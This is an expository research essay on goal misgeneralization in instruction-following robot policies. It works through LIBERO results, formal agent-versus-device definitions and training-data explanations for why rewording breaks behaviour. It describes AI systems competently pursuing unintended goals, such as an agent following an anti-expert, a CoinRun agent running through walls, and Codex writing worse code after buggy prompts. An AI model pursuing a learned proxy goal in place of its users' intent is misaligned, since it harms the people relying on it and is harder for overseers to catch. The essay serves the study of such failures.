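# When Rewording an Instruction Changes Behavior: Capability Failure or Goal Misgeneralization

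## Two explanations for a failure after rewording

An instruction-following system is a trained system that gets its task at run time from an instruction in ordinary language. Examples include chat assistants and robots that act on typed or spoken commands. These systems sometimes do a task when it is worded one way but fail when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. There are two broad explanations. In a capability failure, an ability that the system needs breaks down. For example, it might not recognize a word, find the object, or make the movement correctly. In goal misgeneralization, the system's abilities stay intact, but it competently does something other than what the person intended, because it learned a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

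Most of the controlled evidence comes from robots, because an observer can see which task a robot carries out instead of the requested one. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested π0.5, a robot control model made by the company Physical Intelligence, on 50 layouts of a simulated scene. The robot turned on the stove in all 50 when told to "switch on the stove", but in only one when told to "switch on the hot plate". These success rates don't show what the robot did in the other 49 runs.

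The 2% success rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A run counts as a success if the simulator registers the stove as on at any step before a time limit, and as a failure otherwise, so a robot that froze and a robot that put away the dishes would both count as failures.

### What a success rate leaves out

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to motor actions. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever turns a robot's observations into its next action.) Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text, partly in the hope that its tolerance for varied phrasing will carry over to the robot. They then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, each with an instruction attached. The network learns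 to reproduce the recorded actions. The exact wording that the training data or the benchmark pairs with a task is that task's canonical instruction.

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, write the usual score as S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c], where m is the model, c is the test conditions, and Y is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it does not, so S is the average of Y over many runs. Their criticism concerns c. Two models both succeeded on about 98% of a benchmark's standard starting positions, but when the researchers moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimeters, to spots where a third model still usually succeeded, one scored 89.5% and the other 22.1%. For a failure after rewording, Y is as much of a problem as c, because Y is 0 however the model fails to turn on the stove.

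In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a finer score that sorts each run into one of four categories. A run is a completion if the robot finishes any task the scene allows, whether or not anyone asked for it. Otherwise, it is an attempt if the gripper's fingers touch an object or fixture. If they touch nothing, the run is non-contact motion if the arm travels 5 centimeters or more, and a non-start if it travels less. Given an empty instruction, one policy completed some task in 63.0% of runs, but it completed the task that the benchmark had paired with the starting scene in only 6.5%. The 6.5% figure alone could suggest that the robot mostly did nothing.

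A list like this for the stove has four things the robot might have done. Each at first seems to suggest one explanation but has at least one other possible cause.

| After "switch on the hot plate", the robot... | First reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| does not move | Capability failure: it got no task from the words | A safeguard that stops the arm on unfamiliar text |
| moves about and accomplishes nothing | Capability failure: it has no usable target | A definite target that it cannot reach or that the scene lacks |
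| reaches for the stove's knob and misses | Capability failure in perception or movement; the words did their work | A habit of going to the stove in this scene, whatever the words |
| cleanly completes another task, such as putting a bowl on a plate | Goal misgeneralization | Failure to understand the words, after which a habitual task takes over |

The case in the first row is rarer than one might expect. People who don't understand a command tend to stop and ask, but a VLA learns from demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the robot has finished the task. Some developers also cut out moments when the robot stands still, as Jang and colleagues point out. Such training contains no examples of waiting, so a VLA may act without hesitation even when it doesn't understand the instruction. Prompt movement toward something is therefore weak evidence that it did understand.

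The middle rows need a further distinction, because an "attempt" in the four-way scheme can be an attempt at anything. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) makes this distinction by scoring target selection (which object the robot goes for) separately from execution. The robot is told to grasp one of five objects on a simulated table by name. The grasping movement stays the same across instructions and only the target changes. Besides success, the paper reports whether the robot grasped any object and whether its hand ended within 5 centimeters of the right one. One test trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, with each object appearing in three of five regions of the table, then placed each object in the regions where the model had never seen it. Success fell from 44% to zero. The hand ended near the right object in 2% of runs, down from 100%, but the robot still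 grasped something in 31%, down from 57%.

The robot almost entirely stopped going for its target, but it kept some of its ability to grasp. Grasping of any kind still fell by nearly half, so the skills were less robust than the paper's title suggests. The instruction's wording never changed in this test, so the result is not evidence about rewording, but it does show how much two extra measurements can reveal about a failure scored as zero. In related runs with more scattered objects, most failures were smooth, confident grasping motions toward seemingly arbitrary places. These fluent movements don't fit the table above well, because "Moves about and accomplishes nothing" suggests a confused machine.

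### The LIBERO benchmark

To learn which wrong task a robot carried out, an evaluator needs a scene where wrong tasks are possible and a check for each of them. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of 130 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, which is also where the stove comes from. Three of its suites, LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, have ten tasks each. A fourth suite of 100 tasks is split into LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-10, which is also called LIBERO-Long because its tasks have several steps. Papers most often report results on the four groups of ten, with 50 fixed starting states for each task.

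The suites differ in how much a policy needs the instruction to succeed. In LIBERO-Object the robot must pick up one named grocery item and put it in a basket. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten tasks the target sits in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other four it shifts by at most 1.9 centimeters. All of these positions lie within 5 millimeters of where the target stood in the training demonstrations. A policy could therefore learn where to reach from the look of the table and never use the item's name. Xie and Alanwar (2026) also observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the layout predicts the task in LIBERO-Object, and that the instruction is redundant in LIBERO-Spatial as well. Rewording the instruction is a poor test in such a suite, because a policy that ignores language altogether will pass.

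LIBERO-Goal closes that loophole. Its ten tasks share one kitchen, with the same objects in nearly the same places:

- Bowl (three tasks): put it on the stove, on the plate or on top of the cabinet
- Wine bottle (two tasks): put it on the rack or on top of the cabinet
- Cabinet drawers (two tasks): open the middle one, or open the top one and place the bowl in it
- Cream cheese (one task): put it in the bowl
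- Plate (one task): push it to the front of the stove
- Stove (one task): turn it on

The camera images at the start fit all ten tasks, so only the instruction indicates which one the person wants. Each task in the suite also has its own success condition in the simulator. Jang and colleagues check all ten conditions after every step, so they can tell which task the robot finished even when it was the wrong one.

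Some tasks are harder than others. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), one policy's scores ranged from 48% for putting the bowl in the top drawer to 92% for turning on the stove. A drawer run that fails after a rewording might also have failed under the canonical instruction, so any comparison has to use the same policy and the same starting states under both wordings.

### One agent, two kinds of failure

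The clearest illustration of the two explanations involves no language. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and must visit colored spheres in the right order. The order is new in each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. The agent gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. During training, it often shares the landscape with an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order and may vanish partway through. The agent learns to follow the bot, remember the route and continue alone. None of the reward is for following the bot.

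The researchers then changed the test in two ways. First, they flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure because the agent could no longer navigate with the flipped view.

In the other test they left the view unchanged and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the anti-expert into one wrong sphere after another and lost more reward each time. It kept following even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice the mistake, abandon the partner and explore. In training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" had led to the same behavior, but with the anti-expert they required different behavior,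 and the agent followed its partner. This is goal misgeneralization. Here "goal" means the task that the behavior, seen from outside, accomplishes well, with no claim about desires inside the network.

A capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. In this landscape, an agent that does nothing or wanders at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, but the skilful follower ended far below zero because of its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) makes the general point that incompetence carries the risk of accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The concern in both papers is mainly with systems far more capable than those tested, but the asymmetry holds even for a kitchen robot, where the stakes are modest. A robot that freezes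 at "hot plate" leaves the soup cold, while one that smoothly sets a plastic bowl on the burner may start a fire. The second failure is also harder for a bystander to catch, because the robot seems to be doing its job until the last moment.

### Where the two explanations run together

Capability failure and goal misgeneralization seem easy to tell apart in the agent among the spheres because each test changes something different. Flipping the image impairs what the agent sees, while swapping the partner leaves its sight intact and reveals which goal it was pursuing. Rewording an instruction doesn't separate the two in this way, because interpreting words is one of an instruction-following system's abilities, like seeing and grasping, and is also how the system gets its goal. A new wording therefore tests both the system's ability to interpret words and the goal it gets from them.

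In the stove test, Watts and Cui used the same layouts and matching random seeds for each phrase, so only the words differed. The policy's perfect score under "switch on the stove" shows that it can locate the stove and that the arm can work it, which rules out most capability explanations. Odd text might still disturb the movement itself, because in a VLA the text feeds the same network that produces the motion. The main capability explanation left is a parsing failure, in which the system can't tell from "hot plate" which task the person means. The rival explanation is a wording-keyed target, in which training linked the string "stove" to a course of action regardless of what the string means in the scene.

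Suppose the robot hears "switch on the hot plate" in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, which contains a stove and an ordinary plate, and neatly pushes the plate to the front of the stove. One explanation is that it was trying to do what the person asked but misread "hot plate" as "plate". Another is that it never had that aim, and the word "plate" triggered a routine that it ran skillfully. The video fits both explanations. So even a clean completion of another task, the outcome that looked most like goal misgeneralization, is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

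Langosco and colleagues encountered a general form of this difficulty. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, they could separate capabilities from goals, which are roughly understanding how the environment works and understanding what earns reward. They call the two kinds of failure difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. VLAs are trained largely by supervised learning, because they imitate demonstrations. To choose between the two observers, we would need to know whether the system could have worked out that "hot plate" meant the stove but acted on the surface wording anyway, which the video doesn't show.

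## Definitions of goal misgeneralization applied to a reworded instruction

Two published definitions offer a way to tell a misunderstood instruction from a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a goal and a simple mechanism each explain the behavior. Shah and colleagues look at what the system could do after a little adjustment. Both definitions work well for agents in mazes and landscapes, but they are hard to apply to a robot that hears "switch on the hot plate" and pushes the plate, because the instruction itself has changed.

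### Agents and devices

The definition by Langosco and colleagues builds on an idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). The philosopher Daniel Dennett had observed that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by what they seem to want. Newton's laws make it easier to predict a falling stone's path, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The mechanical description of a network that plays the board game Go is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

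Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation that doesn't refer to what happens inside the system. They define a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as a system described by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes the best available step toward that goal. They start by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, work out how probable the observed behavior would be under each, and apply Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

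They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. The devices could react only to the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 different deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent description by about 940 to one. Even a roundabout trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, was classified as the behavior of an agent.

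The result was less clear-cut for a path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent description fit worse than the alternative when every agent had to keep a single goal throughout, but much better once the researchers allowed agents that occasionally switch goals. Whether a robot that starts toward the stove and then veers to the plate counts as an agent would also depend on whether switching is allowed.

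### Definition 2.1

Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the upper line, R ranges over candidate goals, each written as a reward function. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and η_agt(R) is the prior weight of R, before the behavior is observed. The lower line has the same form, with devices d in place of goals. The upper sum is the agent mixture, and the lower sum is the device mixture.

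Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. If the reward is low but the device mixture, p_dev(τ), is greater on average, it is a capability failure. The calculation also gives evidence about which goal the policy is pursuing, because each goal's weight after the run is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

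To check the definition, the researchers constructed paths by hand on a 20-by-20 grid. Some took the shortest route to where the goal had been during training, although it was now elsewhere. The formula gave these a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Others imitated a policy that has memorized one route and, when started somewhere unfamiliar, moves at random unless it crosses that route. The formula gave these a probability of 0.07. It therefore classified both kinds of path as intended, but the researchers had designed them to be clear cases.

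Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, the robot's ten tasks at least provide a natural list of goals.

### A worked example with ten tasks

Suppose the robot moves in ten steps, with four options at each step. There are ten equally weighted candidate tasks, each with one best option at every step. The only device picks uniformly at random, so any particular path has probability (1/4)^10, or about 9.5 × 10^-7. An agent takes the best option for its task with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30.

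The person says "switch on the hot plate" and the robot goes straight to the plate. An agent with the plate task would produce this path with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. That task has a weight of one tenth, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 0.035, plus a negligible amount from the other nine tasks. The odds favor the agent description by about 36,600 to one. Since the stove stays off, this counts as goal misgeneralization.

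Now suppose the robot wanders, and its path matches the best step for each task on only three of its ten steps. Every task, and therefore the mixture, gives the path a probability of 0.9^3 × (1/30)^7, or about 3.3 × 10^-11. The path is about 28,600 times as probable under the device description, so this is a capability failure.

| Path after "switch on the hot plate" | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Verdict |
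|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps are best for the plate task | 0.035 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Seven steps are best for the plate task | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | Goal misgeneralization, narrowly |
| Six steps are best for the plate task | 6.6 × 10^-8 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | Capability failure |
| Three steps are best for each task | 3.3 × 10^-11 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | Capability failure |

Each wrong step makes the path 27 times less likely for an agent but doesn't change its likelihood for the random device, so the verdict changes from agent to device when the number of good steps drops from seven to six. The verdict could also change if the list of goals were incomplete. For example, a robot that skillfully hovered over the wine bottle could look like a random device because hovering there is not one of the ten tasks.

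This calculation does not involve the robot's understanding of "hot plate", so the result is the same whether the robot misreads the phrase or pursues a goal that depends on the wording. Distinguishing a rule such as "push the plate whenever the text contains the word 'plate'" from "do what the words mean" requires runs with many different instructions.

### Which devices to allow

The uniform device is a weak alternative to the agent mixture. A VLA learns by copying demonstrations, so a more plausible mechanical account is that it replays a memorized movement. Suppose half of the device weight stays on the uniform device and the other half is spread evenly over ten replay devices, each exactly reproducing the demonstrated path for one task. The straight path to the plate then has a device mixture of 0.05, higher than its agent mixture of 0.035, so the same fluent movement now counts as a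 capability failure.

This reversal happens only if the replay devices together hold at least about 35% of the device weight. Spreading the weight evenly over replays of all 1,048,576 possible paths would change nothing, because together those replays are equivalent to the uniform device. The margin is also small, 1.4 to one, because both accounts predict the path well. Their predictions would differ if someone moved the plate, since a replay would end where the plate used to be, but rewording tests usually leave the objects in place.

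Langosco and colleagues describe a policy that has memorized one route as a capability failure. However, the devices in their calculation read only the type of cell in front of them, so they couldn't represent most memorized routes. The memorizing policy moved randomly from an unfamiliar start, which showed that it wasn't behaving like an agent. From the usual start, a short memorized path could look like an agent's.

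A very broad class of devices causes a different problem. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Such a class contains a program that takes any goal and acts on it, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed penalty for the length of that program. The agent description can therefore never outscore the device description by more than this penalty allows. But if the penalty for complex devices is too large, everything may look like an agent.

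*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between shortcut policies and shortcut reward functions, and uses "goal misgeneralization" for the latter. A robot has learned a shortcut policy if the word "plate" triggers a fixed arm movement. If the word makes the robot go for the plate wherever it stands, the robot behaves as though it had learned a shortcut reward function. Both robots would have the same success rate under a reworded instruction.

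Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that dependence on such choices is unavoidable, because any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits every possible behavior. Someone has to decide which goals count as meaningful, and Abel and colleagues treat that decision as part of a reference frame the observer must choose. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of the system.

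I would not give this objection much weight when comparing two wordings, because a researcher can fix the lists of goals and devices in advance and use them for both.

The behavior may then fit the requested task under one wording and a different task under the other, and that difference is a fact about the robot. But the calculation can't show that the robot had a goal in a sense that doesn't depend on those lists.

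### Capability as what a little tuning can bring out

Shah and colleagues give another definition, which also applies outside reinforcement learning. They count a model as capable of task X in setting Y if tuning it to do X well in Y is quick compared with teaching it X from scratch. Tuning can mean fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) or prompt engineering (changing the text the model receives). They call the model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in that setting without tuning.

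Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal. Definition 2.1 does not require those capabilities, so a robot that neatly pushes the plate and could never have worked the stove's knob meets Definition 2.1 but not this one.

In choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues also apply three conditions:

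- P1, misgeneralization: the model behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, without further training.
- P2, robust capabilities: the model visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- P3, attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which the model's score in the new setting is nearly optimal.

The stove test by Watts and Cui fits P1. Its success rates don't settle whether it fits P2 or P3, because both depend on what the robot did in the failed runs. P3 is also stricter than Definition 2.1 about clumsy behavior. A smooth reach that ends just short of the plate may be enough to favor the agent mixture under Definition 2.1, but it doesn't earn a nearly optimal score on any task, as P3 requires.

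A toy example in the same paper shows how much a system's capabilities depend on the meaning of "quickly tune". An assistant books flights using three numbers, which weigh cost, stops and night travel. Shah and colleagues call what counts as quick tuning "thorny" and assume that one may change the three numbers directly. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no number for daytime legs. Under a different rule about permissible tuning, the same assistant would have different capabilities.

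### Does the wording belong to the setting?

For a reworded instruction, the definition has two possible readings.

On one reading, the setting is the kitchen and the person's wish, and someone tuning the system may change the wording. Replacing "hot plate" with "stove" is then minor prompt engineering, and since the robot succeeds with the new wording, it is capable of turning on the stove. But every rewording test begins with a task that the system can do under some wording, usually the canonical one. The capability requirement is therefore met before the test starts, and any failure in which the robot cleanly completes another task counts as goal misgeneralization.

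This reading misclassifies an extreme case. Suppose a robot trained only on English gets the instruction in Finnish and pushes the plate, as it does with any text it can't read. Translating the instruction would fix the behavior, so this reading counts the failure as goal misgeneralization. But the robot couldn't read the request, and the translator would be supplying the ability it lacked.

On the other reading, the setting includes the exact words. The robot must show that it can do what the person wants when the instruction is "switch on the hot plate", and a success under different words belongs to a different setting. The robot then lacks the ability to get from these words to the stove, so the failure is a parsing failure.

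| What happens | Definition 2.1 | Shah and colleagues, if rewording is tuning | Shah and colleagues, if wording is part of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told "hot plate", the robot neatly pushes the plate | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure, unless there is other evidence that it could parse the phrase |
| Told "hot plate", it wanders | Capability failure | Neither: it counts as capable, but no other goal fits | Capability failure, with the same proviso |
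| Told in Finnish, it neatly pushes the plate | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
| It pushes the plate, though other tests show that it links "hot plate" to the stove | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |

Fine-tuning may bring the problem back even when the wording stays fixed. A few demonstrations labeled "switch on the hot plate" might repair the behavior much faster than teaching a robot from scratch to find and turn a knob. But the same might be true of "switch on the blicket", and that wouldn't show that the robot had known what a blicket was. It would be better to compare the two phrases. If the robot needs fewer demonstrations for "hot plate" than for the invented word, it probably had some relevant knowledge already.

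Both readings have a precedent in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model and from which Shah and colleagues took their idea of capability. It lists prompt engineering among the ways to show that a model has a capability. It also reports that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs, and that the gap grew with model size. The researchers interpreted this as misalignment, but they added a caveat that treats the prompt as part of the setting. If Codex wrote worse code because the buggy examples were unfamiliar, it would not really be capable of writing good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of similar bugs.

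The Codex paper also includes a requirement that Shah and colleagues don't spell out. It considers a model misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. In the stove example, the model must be able to turn the knob and to recognize "hot plate" as a request to do so. Success with the canonical wording is evidence only of the first ability. This definition is the most useful one for rewording because it identifies the missing evidence, which is evidence that the model recognizes the reworded request.

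*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) comes close to defining understanding as consistency across wordings. It counts a language model as understanding the user's intent if prompts with the same intent lead to responses whose quality, as judged by an evaluator, follows the same distribution. By that standard, the robot in the stove test has not understood. The standard doesn't distinguish a robot that can't interpret the phrase from one that can but acts on something else. If this were the only standard, a robot that ignores language and does the same thing every time would also meet it.

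If the wording is treated as part of the setting, a strict enough reading could reclassify any wrong goal as a missing ability. For example, one could say that the agent that followed the anti-expert into the wrong spheres lacked the ability to recognize a bad partner. Its past rewards could have corrected it, but an agent can have information without being able to use it. Similarly, a robot's underlying vision-language model may have encountered the phrase "hot plate" without the robot being able to use the phrase to choose a target.

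Whether a misreading is the agent's own error also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Abel and colleagues note that one could draw it around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers. If the layers that process text are outside the boundary, the agent receives a task that has already been misread and pursues it competently, whereas if they are inside, the agent itself has misread the instruction.

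Langosco and colleagues found a case in which two parts of one system fit different goals. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions by the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

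Later formal work mostly assumes away the parsing problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift in its environment. Their agents answer questions, but each question is the unique name of one variable, so there are no paraphrases to misread. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a situation as distinguishing when some policy that is optimal for a substitute goal does badly on the true one. In their main analysis, the policy observes exactly which situation it is in. These assumptions make it possible to prove theorems about goals, but they exclude the question of whether an agent can parse an instruction that says "hot plate".

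### When a failure is both

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that capability failure and goal misgeneralization are often hard to separate in practice, because a system with the wrong goal tends to lose capability too. One example is a skin lesion classifier that learned to associate rulers in the photographs with cancer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as detecting rulers, but to a doctor it is simply bad at detecting cancer. Hadshar also points out that the examples available at the time showed only a pattern of behavior, since nobody could confirm that the systems had learned a goal.

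Hadshar offers the possible reply that a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever its internal representations. This is a reasonable answer when deciding whether to let the robot near a stove, but it is less helpful for repairing the robot, which requires knowing the cause.

Choosing a target can itself require skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studied planning agents that generate their own targets and found that most of them accept impossible targets without checking whether they are feasible. Adding a component that learned to judge feasibility improved performance significantly. Similarly, a robot may choose the wrong target because it can't tell whether "hot plate" refers to the stove or the plate.

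The distinction still matters for deciding what to improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions would usually reduce capability failures. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

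In the kitchen, better grasping would help the robot finish pushing the plate, whether it had misread the phrase "hot plate" or followed a rule tied to the word "plate". Better language understanding should help a robot that misread the phrase, but it might not help one that followed the rule. That robot could learn that a hot plate is a stove, answer questions about it correctly, and still push the plate.

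## How training data can tie a target to wording

Demonstrations can teach a robot to react to the word "plate" in "switch on the hot plate" even if they are all correctly labeled. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use two idealized policies to explain how this can happen. The policies behave alike on the training data but differently elsewhere.

### A grounded policy and a lookup policy

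Each demonstration consists of a scene s as the robot observes it, an instruction ℓ, and the demonstrated movement a. The grounded policy is

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

The expression π(a | ...) is the probability of making movement a, given whatever follows the bar. The term r(ℓ) is what the instruction refers to, such as the stove, and g locates it in the current scene. If someone moves the stove, the output of g changes, and so does the movement.

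The lookup policy is

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), with k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

The function f turns an instruction into a representation (a list of numbers), and d measures the distance between two representations. The ℓ_j are the demonstrated instructions, and argmin_j picks the one closest to ℓ. The result, k(ℓ), is the key. The policy then carries out the behavior paired with that instruction in training. The scene s is not on the right-hand side, so it doesn't affect the choice.

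A crude version of f can produce a result like the one in the stove test. Suppose the similarity of two instructions is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. Among the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, the nearest to "switch on the stove" is "turn on the stove" (3/5). But "switch on the hot plate" is closer to "put the bowl on the plate" (3/7) than to "turn on the stove" (2/7). This lookup policy would therefore turn on the stove under the first wording and put the bowl on the plate under the second. A VLA's learned representation can capture much more than shared words, so the example only shows that a lookup can handle one synonym perfectly and fail on another.

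Real policies do use the scene to some extent. Chen and colleagues kept the instruction to pick up one object but put a different object in its usual place, then shifted this second object by 10 centimeters. In all nine runs, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its shifted position and picked it up, so it wasn't replaying a fixed movement. The key seems to select a family of similar movements, which the policy adjusts to fit the scene.

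### Why the training loss may not separate them

Both policies fit the training data if each instruction comes with only one narrow family of movements. LIBERO comes close to this. Li, Tan and colleagues note in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) that each released LIBERO version of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, was trained on exactly ten instructions, one fixed string per task. Chen and colleagues found that the movements are also narrow. In LIBERO-Spatial, the demonstrations for a given instruction always reach the bowl from the same side.

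Chen and colleagues call the range of movements demonstrated under an instruction its "conditional action support". More demonstrations of the same kind don't widen this range. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, success with exchanged objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success under familiar conditions. They trained only one model on each amount of data, and the largest amount was only four times the smallest, so the result might not hold for much larger datasets.

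The training method of π0.5, called flow matching, makes the problem precise. The model starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a movement. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and rate of change. To train it, developers mix a demonstrated movement a with random noise a_0:

a_t = (1 − t)a_0 + ta

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The correct velocity is a − a_0, and the loss is the squared difference between this and the network's prediction. With a squared loss, the best prediction is the average of all the correct answers that are compatible with the network's inputs:

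v*(a_t, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a_0 | a_t, t, s, ℓ]

Rearranging the mixing formula gives a − a_0 = (a − a_t)/(1 − t), the distance still to go divided by the time left. The network already receives a_t and t, so the scene and the instruction can reduce the loss only by helping to predict a. If the key nearly determines a in the training data, then

E[a − a_0 | a_t, t, s, ℓ] ≈ E[a − a_0 | a_t, t, k(ℓ)]

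A network that uses only the key can then reach almost the same loss as one that finds the stove in the scene.

For example, suppose the stove's position varies slightly, so half of the stove demonstrations reach 9 centimeters to the left and half reach 11. At t = 0, a lookup policy's best prediction is 10, and its squared error is 1 higher than that of a policy that uses the stove's position. The loss therefore slightly favors adjusting to the camera images, which may be why π0.5 can follow an object that has shifted a little. If half of the demonstrations instead reached 10 centimeters to the left and half 10 to the right, the best prediction would be the midpoint, and the added error would be 100. The loss would then strongly favor using the camera images, as long as they showed where the stove was.

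The argument shows that a lookup policy can fit the data, but not that training will produce one. It applies to any loss that only compares predictions with the demonstrated movements, including flow matching.

### When the scene predicts the task

The scene can also reveal the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out that a scene usually allows many tasks, but developers collect enough demonstrations for only a few of them. If the training data has just one task for a scene, a policy can ignore the instruction, as it can in LIBERO-Object.

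Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the instruction and the movement can tell us about each other once we know the scene:

I(ℓ; a | s) ≤ H(ℓ | s)

The left side is that shared information, and H(ℓ | s) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene. If each scene has only one instruction, H(ℓ | s) is zero. With ten equally likely instructions, as at the start of a LIBERO-Goal run, it is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that if H(ℓ | s) is at most ε, the lowest possible training loss of a policy that sees only the scene is at most ε above that of a policy that also reads the instruction.

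Lian and colleagues tested this by training a model without instructions. It succeeded in 90.2% of runs on LIBERO-Spatial, 99.6% on LIBERO-Object and 86.0% on LIBERO-Long, each within 8 percentage points of the same model trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded in only 9.8% of runs, while the model trained with instructions succeeded in 97.4%.

A small difference in loss can come with a large difference in success. Once the arm is moving toward the stove's knob, the image shows which task is under way. If only the first 5% of images in each LIBERO-Goal demonstration leave all ten tasks possible, the average uncertainty about the task is only about 0.17 bits, but the robot has to choose its task during those images.

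Lian and colleagues go further and argue that when the scene determines the instruction, a model can't learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already shows. This claim is too strong, because their inequality describes the training data and doesn't determine what a network will do with a new combination of scene and instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested each instruction with the other task's angle. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle to the wrong bowl. When the researchers replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma and used the same training data, it became highly prone to doing so.

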